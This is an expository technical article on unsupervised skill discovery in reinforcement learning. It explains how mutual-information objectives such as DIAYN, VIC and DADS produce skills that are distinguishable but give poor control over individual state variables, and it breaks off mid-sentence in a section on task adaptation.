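# Why mutual-information skill discovery yields diverse but poorly controlled behaviours in reinforcement learning

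## Skills, state variables and what counts as control

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. In unsupervised skill discovery, a branch of this field, the agent first practises without any reward from a task. It learns a set of behaviours, called skills, which it can reuse when a task arrives. Since there is no task by which to judge the behaviours during practice, the common approach is to reward the agent for making its skills different from one another.

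A household robot might learn four skills in this way. One ends at the sink and tips over a cup on the way. Another ends at the table and pushes a chair aside. A third ends by the window and pulls down the curtain. The fourth ends at the dresser, opens a drawer and knocks a lamp to the floor. Anyone who looks at the room afterwards can tell which skill the robot used. But no skill opens the drawer without disturbing something else, so a person who wants only the drawer opened has no suitable skill to choose.

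In simulated kitchens, often only a few of the skills move any object. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm in a kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. They gave each of four methods 16 skills, did 50 runs with randomly drawn skills, and counted a task as learned if at least one run completed it. Of the two methods based on mutual information (explained below), DIAYN learned 4 tasks and DADS learned none. LSD, which rewards distance travelled, learned 2. The new method, CSD, gives more reward for changes that the robot rarely achieves, and it learned 10.

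Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *SUSD*, used a different kitchen, with butter, a meatball, a pot and a stove. They ran trained robots for 10,000 steps, switching to a random skill every 50 steps, and repeated this eight times. Skills from CSD, LSD and METRA (a later distance-based method) never put the butter or the meatball in the pot, or the pot on the stove or on a marked target. CSD's drop from 10 tasks to none is probably due in large part to the tasks, since an arm can push a cabinet door by swinging about but can hardly put butter in a pot that way. Both tests are also lenient. A run that opens the microwave and sweeps the kettle off the stove still counts as a success, so even CSD's 10 tasks don't prove that the robot can change one thing at a time.

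### Policies, skills and the controller that picks them

Researchers model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function p(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Many definitions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

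Skill discovery starts from the same process without the reward function. The policy takes one more input, the skill variable z, and becomes a skill-conditioned policy π(a|s,z). In the usual procedure, described in *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023), the algorithm draws z from a fixed distribution p(z) at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The variable may be a label, say from 1 to 16, or a vector of real numbers. One neural network handles all values of z, and a skill is the network's behaviour for one fixed value. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DIAYN, also requires a skill to change the state in a consistent way. This matters because a behaviour that ends somewhere new each time is of little use to anyone choosing it for its result.

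Training then runs in two phases. In the first, the agent learns π(a|s,z) with no task reward. In the second, a second policy, the high-level controller, learns from a task reward, and its actions are values of z. In the 2023 kitchen experiment, the controller received the state and the task, chose a skill, let the frozen skill policy act for 10 steps, and chose again. Over 200 steps, such a controller makes 20 decisions instead of 200, which is its main benefit when rewards are rare. However, the controller can only switch between skills, not alter them. If every skill that opens the drawer also knocks over the lamp, the controller must either use another skill to put the lamp back or leave it knocked over.

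The two phases are only a convention. Some researchers instead take the best skill and continue training it on the task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes an agent, Wayfarer, that has no separate first phase. It learns its skills from the experience it gathers while choosing what to do on the task, and the new skills change what it can do next. Most of the evidence on control, however, comes from agents that learn skills first and tasks afterwards.

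### States that come in parts

Checking whether a skill changed the drawer "and nothing else" requires a state that is divided into parts. The standard notation is S = S¹ × … × Sᴺ, where each state s is a list (s¹, …, sᴺ) and each entry is a state variable. A variable can be a single number, such as one indicating whether a drawer is open, or a block of numbers. For example, the kitchen state in *SUSD* has 142 numbers in seven blocks, including 33 for the arm and 22 for the pot.

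A process with such a state is a factored Markov decision process. The papers on skills mostly mean no more by this than the division itself. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, use a stricter definition, in which the transition function also splits into a product

T(s′|s,a) = ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(sᵢ′ | pa(sᵢ′), a),

where pa(sᵢ′) stands for the few current variables that matter for the next value of variable i. Their example is a desk lamp with two switches, one for power and one for the colour of the light. Each switch affects one property and leaves the other to itself, so the two are independently controllable. The lamp's weight is also a property, but no action of the agent affects it.

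Skills can fail to use this independence. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent learning to drive. The car has separate controls for speed, steering and headlights, but changing z may alter all three at once. Hu and colleagues call such skills entangled. To switch on the headlights, a controller then has to search for a value of z that also keeps the speed and direction right.

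### Measuring difference in bits

The reward in the first phase usually comes from information theory. The entropy of the skill variable, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures how uncertain one is about which skill is running. With four equally likely skills each term contributes ¼ × 2 = ½, and the total is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the skill. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a look at the state removes:

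I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

Here H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about the skill that remains after seeing the state. If each of the four skills leads to a different state, no uncertainty remains and I(S;Z) is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same mixture of states, the full 2 bits of uncertainty remain and I(S;Z) is 0. If the state narrows the choice to two equally likely skills, I(S;Z) is 1 bit.

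The measure is symmetric, so one can also write it as H(S) − H(S|Z). It is high when the states vary a great deal overall but each skill has a predictable result. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, give an example with three skills (they call them options), of which the first always leads to one state and the other two always lead to a second state. They argue that the agent really has only two options. If the agent uses the three skills equally often, I(S;Z) is about 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three distinct results. If it uses the first skill half of the time, I(S;Z) rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two results.

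Computing H(Z|S) exactly is infeasible in a large environment, so skill-discovery methods estimate it with a discriminator, a learned model q(z|s) that guesses the skill from the state. But even the exact quantity does not depend on how many variables differ between two states, because the formula treats each state as a label. The household robot that knocks over the lamp still scores 2 bits, the maximum for four skills.

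### Three properties behind the word "diverse"

Papers often call a set of skills diverse without specifying which of three properties is meant. The skills may be distinguishable, meaning that you can tell from the state which one is running. They may have coverage, meaning that together they reach many states. Or they may give control of a variable, meaning that you can reliably bring it to a chosen value by choosing a skill, without unwanted changes elsewhere. Four small cases, each with four equally likely skills and a drawer that starts closed, show that a set of skills can have some of these properties without the others.

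| What the four skills do | I(S;Z) | Coverage | Control of the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to four places and disturb something different in each | 2 bits | Wide | None |
| Raise the hand by slightly different heights and turn the wrist by slightly different angles | 2 bits | A few centimetres | None |
| Ignore z and wander through the house at random | 0 bits | Wide | None |
| One opens the drawer and changes nothing else; three do nothing | 0.81 bits | Two states | Yes |

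The last row also shows that control requires some mutual information between z and the state, because if z had no effect on the state, it would have no effect on the drawer. But a small amount is enough, and high mutual information is not evidence of control.

Cases like the second row occur in practice. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) warns that a policy can encode z in whether the end of an arm rises 9 cm or 10 cm, and shows skills that all seem to perform the same clockwise turn. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart, and they made each skill act as randomly as possible to push the skills apart. Papers from 2026 still mention the problem, including *COLLIE* (2026), which notes that maximising mutual information can produce static behaviours.

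Distinguishability is the easiest of the three to measure. One checks how often the discriminator predicts the skill correctly, or uses its predictions to estimate I(S;Z). Coverage is a count, and papers count different things. In their 2023 experiments with CSD, Park and colleagues counted the squares of the table that an object had entered, but for walking robots they counted the squares that the robot itself had entered. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah counted separately for each of ten simulated agents and reported the worst count beside the average, which exposes a method that moves nine agents but not the tenth. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, ran every possible chain of a given number of skills and measured the fraction of all states in which some chain ended. This last measure is the closest to control, because chains can end in many different states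 only if later skills do not undo the work of earlier ones.

Control is the hardest to measure, and no single number measures it fully. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) proposed "selectivity", which divides the change in one feature of the state by the total change in all features. If the drawer feature changes by 3 and all the others together by 1, selectivity is ¾, and it reaches 1 only when the drawer alone changes. Selectivity penalises a skill for disturbing other variables but not for being unreliable. A skill that moves the drawer to a random position each time, and touches nothing else, also scores 1. Colaço Carr and colleagues count side effects, which are changes to variables that a skill was not meant to change, and test whether a controller can finish tasks that penalise such changes.

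Hu and colleagues measured this gap most clearly. They trained a skill variable z with several components to maximise plain I(S;Z) in three simulated environments, then scored 100,000 steps of the resulting behaviour on two measures that range from 0 to 1. Informativeness, which reflects how well skills and states predict each other, was between 0.75 and 0.82. Disentanglement, which is high when each component of z affects only one state variable, was between 0.002 and 0.017. Disentanglement is a slightly stricter test than control as defined here, since some combination of components might still open the drawer without changing anything else, but a controller would have to find that combination among all the others.

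The same paper contains a real example of the wandering robot in the third row. CIC, which Hu and colleagues describe as rewarding the agent only for visiting varied states, performed very badly when a controller had to use its skills. They think this was likely because the skills were hard to tell apart, so the controller couldn't pick the right one. Distinguishability is therefore useful, but not sufficient for control.

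The word "control" can also cause confusion because papers use it in different senses. Gregor and colleagues use it for the number of different states that an agent can reliably reach, measured by mutual information. In that sense, the household robot has all the control that four skills can give. This sense would coincide with the one used above if the agent had a skill for every state, because one of those states is "drawer open, all else unchanged". But a room with 20 two-valued variables has about a million states, and agents in these experiments often have 16 skills. Park and colleagues use "controllability" in a third sense, for the agent's ability to move things that are hard to move, such as objects outside its own body.

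Colaço Carr and colleagues state that the usual objectives produce varied behaviour but little control over any single state variable. We need to explain why objectives that reward distinguishable skills, and the later objectives that reward skills that travel far, so often have this result. We also need to explain what to add to the reward, or tell the agent about its environment, to get a skill that opens a drawer without knocking over a lamp.

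## How the mutual-information reward is computed and trained

A reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a reward for every step, but I(S;Z) is one number for a whole set of skills. Skill-discovery methods get from one to the other by writing I(S;Z) as an average over single visits to states. Putting the definitions of the two entropies into the formula gives

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)].

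Here E means the average over skills drawn from p(z) and the states they visit. The prior p(z) is the probability of the current skill before the state is observed, and the posterior p(z|s) is its probability afterwards. A visit adds more to this average when the state more strongly indicates the skill that produced it.

### A stand-in for the posterior

The designer chooses the prior, so p(z) poses no difficulty. The posterior does. By Bayes' rule,

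p(z|s) = p(s|z) p(z) / Σ p(s|z′) p(z′),

where the sum runs over all skills z′. One would have to know how often every skill visits s. In a small grid one could count the visits, but a simulated robot's state may have a hundred real numbers, and the robot practically never enters exactly the same state twice.

The discriminator q(z|s), usually a neural network, takes the posterior's place. To see what this costs, add log q(z|s) to the formula and subtract it again:

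I(S;Z) = E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] + E[log p(z|s) − log q(z|s)].

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior to the discriminator, averaged over states. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Leaving it out gives

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

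This is the variational lower bound, which Gregor and colleagues used to learn skills in 2016. It is lower than I(S;Z) by the average KL divergence between the true posterior and q, so it equals I(S;Z) only when q matches the true posterior at every state the skills visit.

Suppose that four skills are equally likely and that the true posterior at some state is 70% for the first skill and 10% for each of the others. That state contributes 0.45 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms). An untrained discriminator that assigns 25% to every skill yields an average of 0. An overconfident one that assigns 97% to the first skill and 1% to each of the others yields −0.02, because its losses on visits by the other three skills outweigh its gains on visits by the first. Only the true posterior yields the full 0.45. On average, a poor discriminator makes skills look less distinguishable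 than they are.

### What a visit earns

Without the average, the bound becomes a reward for a single visit:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

With K equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/K and the reward is log K + log q(z|s). For four skills it takes these values:

| Probability that the discriminator gives to the running skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
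| 0.1 | −0.92 |

The maximum reward with K skills is log K, which is 1.39 nats for four skills (the 2 bits in the household robot example), 2.77 for 16 and 3.91 for 50. Once the discriminator identifies a skill with certainty, no change in behaviour can increase the reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues include log K, which is the same for every skill and state, because log q(z|s) alone is never above zero. Without the constant, each further step would lower the agent's total reward, so a simulated one-legged hopper, whose episode ends when it falls over, would do best to fall at once. Adding log K makes the reward zero or more wherever the discriminator does at least as well as chance. The constant matters only if the agent can end an episode early, and a short code example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omits it.

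### One round of training

DIAYN starts each round of training by drawing a skill, say number 3 of 4. The policy π(a|s,z) then acts with z = 3 for the whole episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps. Every state it visits becomes an example labelled 3, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

Training uses these examples for two updates. The first update trains the discriminator like any classifier, changing its parameters to increase log q(3|s) on the states just visited. In the second, each of those states gets the reward log q(3|s) + log 4, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards. The discriminator stays fixed during this update and acts as an ordinary reward function. The process then repeats with a newly drawn skill.

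The discriminator's update narrows the gap between I(S;Z) and its lower bound without changing I(S;Z), because the agent's behaviour stays the same. The policy's update raises the bound. If the gap was zero beforehand, I(S;Z) must rise by at least as much as the bound, because it started equal to the bound and can't fall below it. In practice the discriminator never fully closes the gap, so I(S;Z) isn't guaranteed to rise. Eysenbach and colleagues say they cannot prove convergence for neural networks, but they note that the two networks cooperate, because both updates raise the same bound. Methods in which two networks compete are often less stable.

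### A reward that moves

The reward for a given state changes in every round because q does. At the start of the household robot's training, the discriminator gives every skill a probability of 25% in every state, so all rewards are zero. Suppose that by chance 40% of the visits to the sink happen under skill 1 and 20% under each of the others. Once the discriminator has learned this, the reward for visiting the sink is 0.47 under skill 1 and −0.22 under the others. Training then makes the policy visit the sink more often under skill 1 and less often under the other skills. When skill 1 accounts for 70% of the visits, its reward at the sink is 1.03, and the reward for the others is −0.92.

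So an early accident decides which skill gets the sink. Eysenbach and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in the skills when they varied the random seed, so the full set seems to depend less on luck. They also tracked the average of log q(z|s) while the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned 20 skills. The average, which would be about −3 at chance level, kept rising throughout training.

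A reward that changes during training is hard to learn from. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives one reason: if the discount factor is close to 1, a state's value depends on rewards many steps away, and changes in those rewards take a long time to propagate back. Gregor and colleagues ran into this problem when their first algorithm, which worked with a simple linear model and a small number of skills, failed with neural networks. They got it to work by freezing the reward while the policy learned, then freezing the policy while the discriminator learned. Even so, only some of their runs with a continuous skill variable succeeded.

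In *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere* (2023), a discriminator trained only on the latest experience did worse than one trained on all stored experience, possibly because new training overwrote what the network had learned earlier and made its output unstable. But stored experience includes behaviour from earlier versions of the skills, so a discriminator trained on all of it approximates an average over past behaviour rather than the current posterior, which loosens the bound. The paper also notes that the policy discounts later rewards while the discriminator weights early and late states equally, but correcting this mismatch made almost no difference to the results.

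### Which states have to reveal the skill

The derivation works for any pair of quantities, so a designer can choose what should reveal the skill. Gregor and colleagues chose the state in which the skill ends. Their method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), maximises

I(S_f;Z|s₀) = H(Z|s₀) − H(Z|S_f,s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state and S_f the final one. The agent receives log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀) once, when the skill ends, and the route it took there makes no difference. One aim was to estimate the agent's empowerment, which *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines as the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state it leads to.

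The first experiment used a grid in which the agent could step in four directions or stay put, and in which a random push followed one step in five. The agent learned thirty skills that led to different, well-defined places. Gregor and colleagues then tried a version that was easier to train. In this version, one network chooses the actions and a second network, which also receives the final observation, is trained to infer them, without a separate skill variable. In a four-room grid of 25 by 25 squares, it reached an average of 6.0 nats, which corresponds to about 400 states (e⁶·⁰ ≈ 403) that the agent can reach reliably. It reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 states, in a small grid with three blocks to push. Objects that moved at random did not lower the score, because nothing the agent did could make them informative.

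Such totals don't show whether the agent can move one block without moving the others. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that the second version's reward is biased, which keeps the agent from reaching the highest possible empowerment.

DIAYN followed in 2018 and rewarded every visited state, not just the last one. Its full objective also includes the actions A:

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

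The two sides are equal because I(A;Z|S) is H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), so H(A|S) cancels. Subtracting I(A;Z|S) discourages skills that differ only in their actions, such as two ways of gripping a cup that doesn't move in either case. On the right-hand side, the first two terms give the discriminator reward. The third term, which Eysenbach and colleagues multiplied by 0.1, is a bonus for acting randomly.

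The bonus is meant to spread the skills out. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them and become hard to recognise, so it earns more reward by staying well away. In a simple grid, two skills reach the maximum mutual information, log 2, whether each roams over its own half or stands still on its own square, and only the bonus favours roaming. In a test with a point moving in a box, a small bonus left large parts of the box unvisited, while a very large one made the skills difficult to tell apart.

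DIAYN also keeps p(z) fixed, whereas VIC can learn it, so that skills with a high reward are chosen more often. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the skills that are already distinct then get most of the practice, so the rest never improve. When they let p(z) change in a run with 50 skills, the effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)), fell by a factor of ten.

In the original experiments, the half-cheetah learned without any task reward to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. The hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. Some of its skills scored at least 1,000 points on the standard hopping task, where algorithms trained on the task usually score between 1,000 and 3,000. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, did less well. Its skills moved it in many directions, but mostly in arcs and never straight ahead. A discriminator can recognise an arc as easily as a straight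 line, so the reward did not favour straight paths.

Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a high-level controller to choose among the learned skills. The half-cheetah quickly learned to jump over hurdles, and the ant learned to visit five points in order, with a reward only for reaching each one. Both did better than algorithms that learned the tasks without skills. The ant improved further when the discriminator saw only its centre of mass instead of the whole state. This is early evidence that the choice of variables for the discriminator matters, though here a person chose them, knowing that the task was about position.

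The DIAYN objective itself can limit exploration, even when training works perfectly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a five-state environment in which one action reveals a hidden fact about how the environment works. They proved that, even with a perfect discriminator, every set of skills that maximises the exact DIAYN objective there discovers this fact with probability at most one half.

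The third method asks for something more local. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, introduced DADS, which maximises the information that the skill gives about the next state S′ when the current state is known:

I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z).

Instead of a discriminator, DADS learns a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts the next state. The reward compares the model's prediction for the running skill with its average prediction for L skills drawn from the prior:

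r = log q(s′|s,z) − log[(1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ)].

The reward for a step is high when the model gives it a high probability under the current skill and a low probability under the others. If there are four equally likely skills and the average includes all of them, the reward equals that of a discriminator built from the model's predictions by Bayes' rule, so the maximum is again 1.39 nats.

The exact formula, however, contains p(s′|s), the probability of the next state averaged over skills, which nobody can compute in a large environment. Errors in the model's prediction for the running skill make the estimate too low, as in the bound above, but errors in the average that replaces p(s′|s) make it too high. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is therefore no longer a proper lower bound. Drawing the comparison skills from the prior also assumes that any skill might be running in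 any state, which they consider reasonable for walking robots.

DADS learned several gaits for the half-cheetah and the ant, and stable walking for a simulated humanoid, which falls over easily. It mostly avoided flips, because landings are hard to predict. Sharma and colleagues had both DADS and DIAYN distinguish the ant's skills by position alone, then ran each skill many times. Repeats of the same skill ended in much more scattered places with DIAYN than with DADS, probably because a DIAYN skill earns the same reward anywhere in the region that identifies it. A high-level controller could steer the ant to a goal with DADS's skills but not with DIAYN's. DADS's prediction model also let the agent plan a route by simulating skills, with no training on the task.

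The experiment tests reliability but not side effects, because the ant had nothing around it to disturb and only its position counted in the task.

### Variety for its own sake

A language model that answers the same maths question five times often makes the same mistake each time. If a computer can check the answers, only one of the five has to be right, so varied attempts are valuable even if no one can control how they vary. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a strategy number from 1 to 5 in front of each question and uses it as the skill variable. The reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the current number and its average probability under all five. The method needs no discriminator because the language model can compute these probabilities itself.

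The sum over tokens can exceed the mutual information between number and answer, which is at most log 5, or 1.61 nats. The average gives the five numbers equal weight at every token, even when earlier tokens have already revealed the number, so the reward can keep growing as the answer gets longer. In one run the reward averaged about 8 towards the end of training.

Shah and colleagues combined this reward with one for correct answers and tested three models on 500 school maths problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of five answers was right. The best run of Qwen 2.5–7B solved 93.0%, compared with 89.8% after training for correctness alone. Llama 3.1–8B improved from 93.2% to 94.0%, which is only four more problems. A smaller model, distilled from R1, fell from 75.6% to 60.6%.

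The variety was often shallow. Shah and colleagues observed that differences between tokens tend to reflect formatting or paraphrase, and one Qwen model made its answers distinct by writing them in Spanish, Chinese or the syntax of a programming language. Some runs collapsed into five distinguishable kinds of gibberish. *ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) makes the same criticism and tests variety differently. A second language model, instructed to ignore style, judges whether two solutions take different approaches.

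## Why distinguishable skills need not control any particular variable

A mutual-information reward depends on how well the state identifies the skill, and any part of the state can do the identifying. Switching to Spanish to make its answer distinct is one of many ways a language model can earn this reward, and a robot has just as many. Colaço Carr and colleagues attribute the lack of control to the reward not specifying which state variables should change.

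### Four cells and two lamps

For example, a robot might be in a corridor with four cells and two lamps. A state consists of the robot's position X and the lamps L = (L₁, L₂), which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The robot starts in cell 1 with both lamps off, and it has four equally likely skills. To keep the calculation short, the mutual information depends only on the state in which a skill ends, as in Variational Intrinsic Control.

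In set A, each skill moves the robot to a different one of the four cells without touching a lamp. In set B, each skill produces a different one of the four lamp patterns and returns the robot to its starting cell. In set C, each skill moves the robot to a different cell and sets the lamps on the way. Skill 1 ends in cell 1 with both lamps off, skill 2 in cell 2 with only lamp 1 on, skill 3 in cell 3 with only lamp 2 on, and skill 4 in cell 4 with both on.

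| Information about the skill, in bits | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the position, I(X;Z) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| In lamp 1, I(L₁;Z) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In lamp 2, I(L₂;Z) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In the whole state, I(X,L;Z) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What a controller can change on its own | Position | Either lamp | Nothing |

A lamp carries 1 bit in sets B and C because it is on under two of the four skills, so observing it halves the number of possible skills. In set C, the entries for the separate variables add up to 4 bits, although the whole state carries only 2, because the position and the lamps give the same information. A controller cannot turn on lamp 1 without going to cell 2, or go to cell 2 without having a lamp lit.

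The difference grows when a controller runs several skills in a row. Suppose that skills in set A leave the lamps unchanged, skills in set B leave the position unchanged, and each skill in set C always ends in its own combination of position and lamps. The controller can reach only four states with set C, however many skills it runs. With the eight skills of sets A and B together, it can reach all 16 by choosing one skill for the cell and one for the lamps. Yet these eight skills score only 2.75 bits from the starting state, because "go to cell 1" and "turn both lamps off" both leave that state unchanged. Eight skills that end in any eight different combinations score the full 3 bits.

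### When the position gives the skill away

The chain rule of information theory shows why the lamps drop out of the reward. It splits the information in the whole state into the part that the position carries and the part that the lamps add for someone who already knows the position:

I(X,L;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(L;Z|X).

The last term equals H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,L), so it can't exceed H(Z|X), the uncertainty about the skill that remains once the position is known. In sets A and C the position identifies the skill, so H(Z|X) is 0 and the lamps add no information, whether they stay off or change with every skill. In set B the robot always returns to its cell, so the position term is 0 and the lamps provide both bits.

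The same is true of the reward for a single visit. Once the discriminator assigns probability 1 to skill 2 in cell 2, the robot receives the maximum reward of 1.39 nats there whether lamp 1 is on or off. Learning to work the lamp would not increase that reward, and knocking the switch in passing does not reduce it.

Park and colleagues give an example of this from FetchPush, a simulated task in which a robot arm can push an object. DIAYN, trained with a two-dimensional continuous skill variable, moved the gripper along different paths but did not interact with the object. They explain that simple skills can already fully optimise the objective, so the agent has no incentive to learn harder ones. Here the gripper corresponds to the position, and the object to the lamps.

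The robot does get a reward for using the lamps while its position leaves some doubt about the skill, but that reward can reinforce a side effect. Suppose the floor is so slippery that the final cell only narrows the skill down to two candidates, leaving one bit of uncertainty. The robot can earn the reward for that bit by turning lamp 1 on under one candidate and leaving it off under the other, so the lamp labels where the robot was trying to go.

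With more skills, the lamps are also needed to tell them apart. Distinguishing eight skills takes 3 bits, and position among four cells can supply only 2. With 16 skills, reaching the maximum of 4 bits requires a skill for every combination of cell and lamp states, including "lamp 1 on, all else unchanged". Each additional lamp doubles the number of skills required.

With fewer skills, a useful one may still turn up by luck. If K skills end in K different states drawn at random from N, the chance that a particular state is among them is K/N. For "lamp 1 on, all else unchanged" in the corridor, that is 4 in 16. For 16 skills in the room with 20 two-valued variables, it is 1 in 65,536. Training doesn't draw end states at random. Leaving a lamp alone is often easier than switching it, which favours sets like A, whereas an arm that sweeps across a crowded table disturbs things by default. But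 when the lamps are left alone, the layout of the room is the reason, because the reward is the same either way. Hu and colleagues found that the components of z almost never matched single state variables, which is about what one would expect from such an objective.

### A centimetre counts as much as ten metres

Mutual information stays the same under any invertible change in how one describes the state:

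I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z) for every invertible f.

I(S;Z) is the average of log [p(s|z)/p(s)]. Stretching the state space by a factor of 1,000 divides both densities by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The discriminator can also remain just as accurate, since it can undo the stretching before it predicts the skill. As Park and colleagues point out, the objective therefore does not depend on how far a skill travels. Set A scores 2 bits whether its cells are 1 cm or 10 m apart.

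In practice, how much an end point reveals about the skill depends on how far apart the skills' targets are relative to the noise. If two equally likely skills have targets 1 cm apart, and their end points scatter around those targets in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the end point gives about 0.16 bits of information about the skill. With targets 6 cm apart, it gives 0.99 bits. Moving the targets from 6 cm to 10 m apart adds less than 0.01 bits, so the agent has almost no reason to separate its skills further. Methods that reward movement along a latent direction add an incentive to travel farther.

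The function f can also mix variables, which matters more for control. For example, f could swap "cell 2, both lamps off" with "cell 2, only lamp 1 on", and make similar swaps in cells 3 and 4. This function is invertible and turns the end states of set A into those of set C. I(S;Z) is therefore the same for both sets, so no objective that depends on I(S;Z) alone can rank set A above set C. A better discriminator or a longer training run doesn't change this. To rank one set above the other, an objective needs information about which parts of the state belong together or how far apart two states are.

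### The skills at the corners

The tie between sets A and C concerns a fixed number of skills. One can also ask which skills an algorithm would choose if it could pick freely from all possible policies. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, answered this with geometry. They describe each policy by the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

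ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pₜ(s),

where Pₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. In a world with three states, a policy is then a list of three numbers that add up to 1, which one can draw as a point in a triangle.

Not every point is achievable, because the environment may prevent the agent from staying in certain states. But if two points are achievable, so is every point on the line between them, because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two policies. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and no dents. The expected reward of a policy is, up to a constant factor, Σ ρ(s)r(s). This is linear in ρ, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope. Conversely, every corner is optimal for some reward. Someone who doesn't yet know the task would ideally want one skill for each corner.

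Mutual information also has a geometric meaning. It equals the average KL divergence from each skill's point to the average point of all skills:

I(S;Z) = E[KL(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s))].

An algorithm that can choose how often to use each policy raises this average by more often choosing policies that lie further out. At the optimum, the skills in use are all corners and equally far from the average, and no achievable policy is further away.

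So every skill that the optimum selects is the best possible policy for some task. This guarantee is limited because the task can be a strange one. For example, skill 2 in set C ends in the right state for a task that rewards being in cell 2 with only lamp 1 on, but it doesn't help someone who wants the lamp on and the robot at home.

The equal distances also limit the number of skills. With |S| states, the average point has |S| − 1 free coordinates because its coordinates must sum to 1. The common distance is one more unknown, for a total of |S|. Each skill adds one equation setting its distance from the average equal to the common distance. The equations for |S| skills fix all the unknowns, and the equation for a further skill would normally contradict them. The optimum therefore contains at most |S| distinct skills, unless extra corners happen to lie at the same distance. It may contain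 fewer, as in one three-state example with only two. If the agent has room for more skills than the optimum contains, the extra ones are duplicates.

The number of corners, however, can be as high as |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners but at most ten skills. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that maximising I(S;Z) will in general miss some optimal policies, possibly exponentially many. Adding the actions to the mutual information doesn't solve the problem. In a three-state example with six corners, maximising either version of the objective found three of them. The proofs assume that a skill can be any policy, whereas a neural network can represent only some policies. They also concern single skills. A controller that switches skills every few steps can behave in ways that no single skill does, provided that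 the skills it combines don't undo each other's effects.

In one sense, though, the result is the best possible. Suppose an agent starts from some state distribution ρ, and an adversary then chooses the reward. The agent adapts to a new distribution ρ*, and its cost is

regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

Regret is how much less reward the adapted agent earns than the best policy would, and the KL term penalises the agent for moving away from its starting state distribution. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved that the worst-case sum of the two is smallest when the agent starts from the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. The agent can produce this average by picking one of these skills at random and running it. The adversary does best by choosing a reward whose ideal policy is as far as possible from the start, so the best start minimises the distance to the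 furthest policy.

Suppose the only corners are four policies, each staying in a different state. Their even average is 2 bits from each of them. A starting policy that spends 70% of its time in state 1 and 10% in each of the others is 0.51 bits from the policy that stays in state 1, but 3.32 bits from each of the other three.

The guarantee assumes that the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another, without exploring or working out which changes to its network would produce the move. The paper calls this model of learning somewhat unrealistic. The guarantee also holds only for the optimum over all policies. In the corridor, the four skills of set A never visit a state with a lamp on, so the distance from their average state distribution to that of a policy that keeps lamp 1 on is infinite.

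### Starting from a skill instead of the average

In practice, few algorithms start from the average. As Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, point out, most take one of the learned skills and continue training it on the task. What matters then is how far the nearest skill is from the ideal policy. Yang and colleagues define the worst-case adaptation cost as

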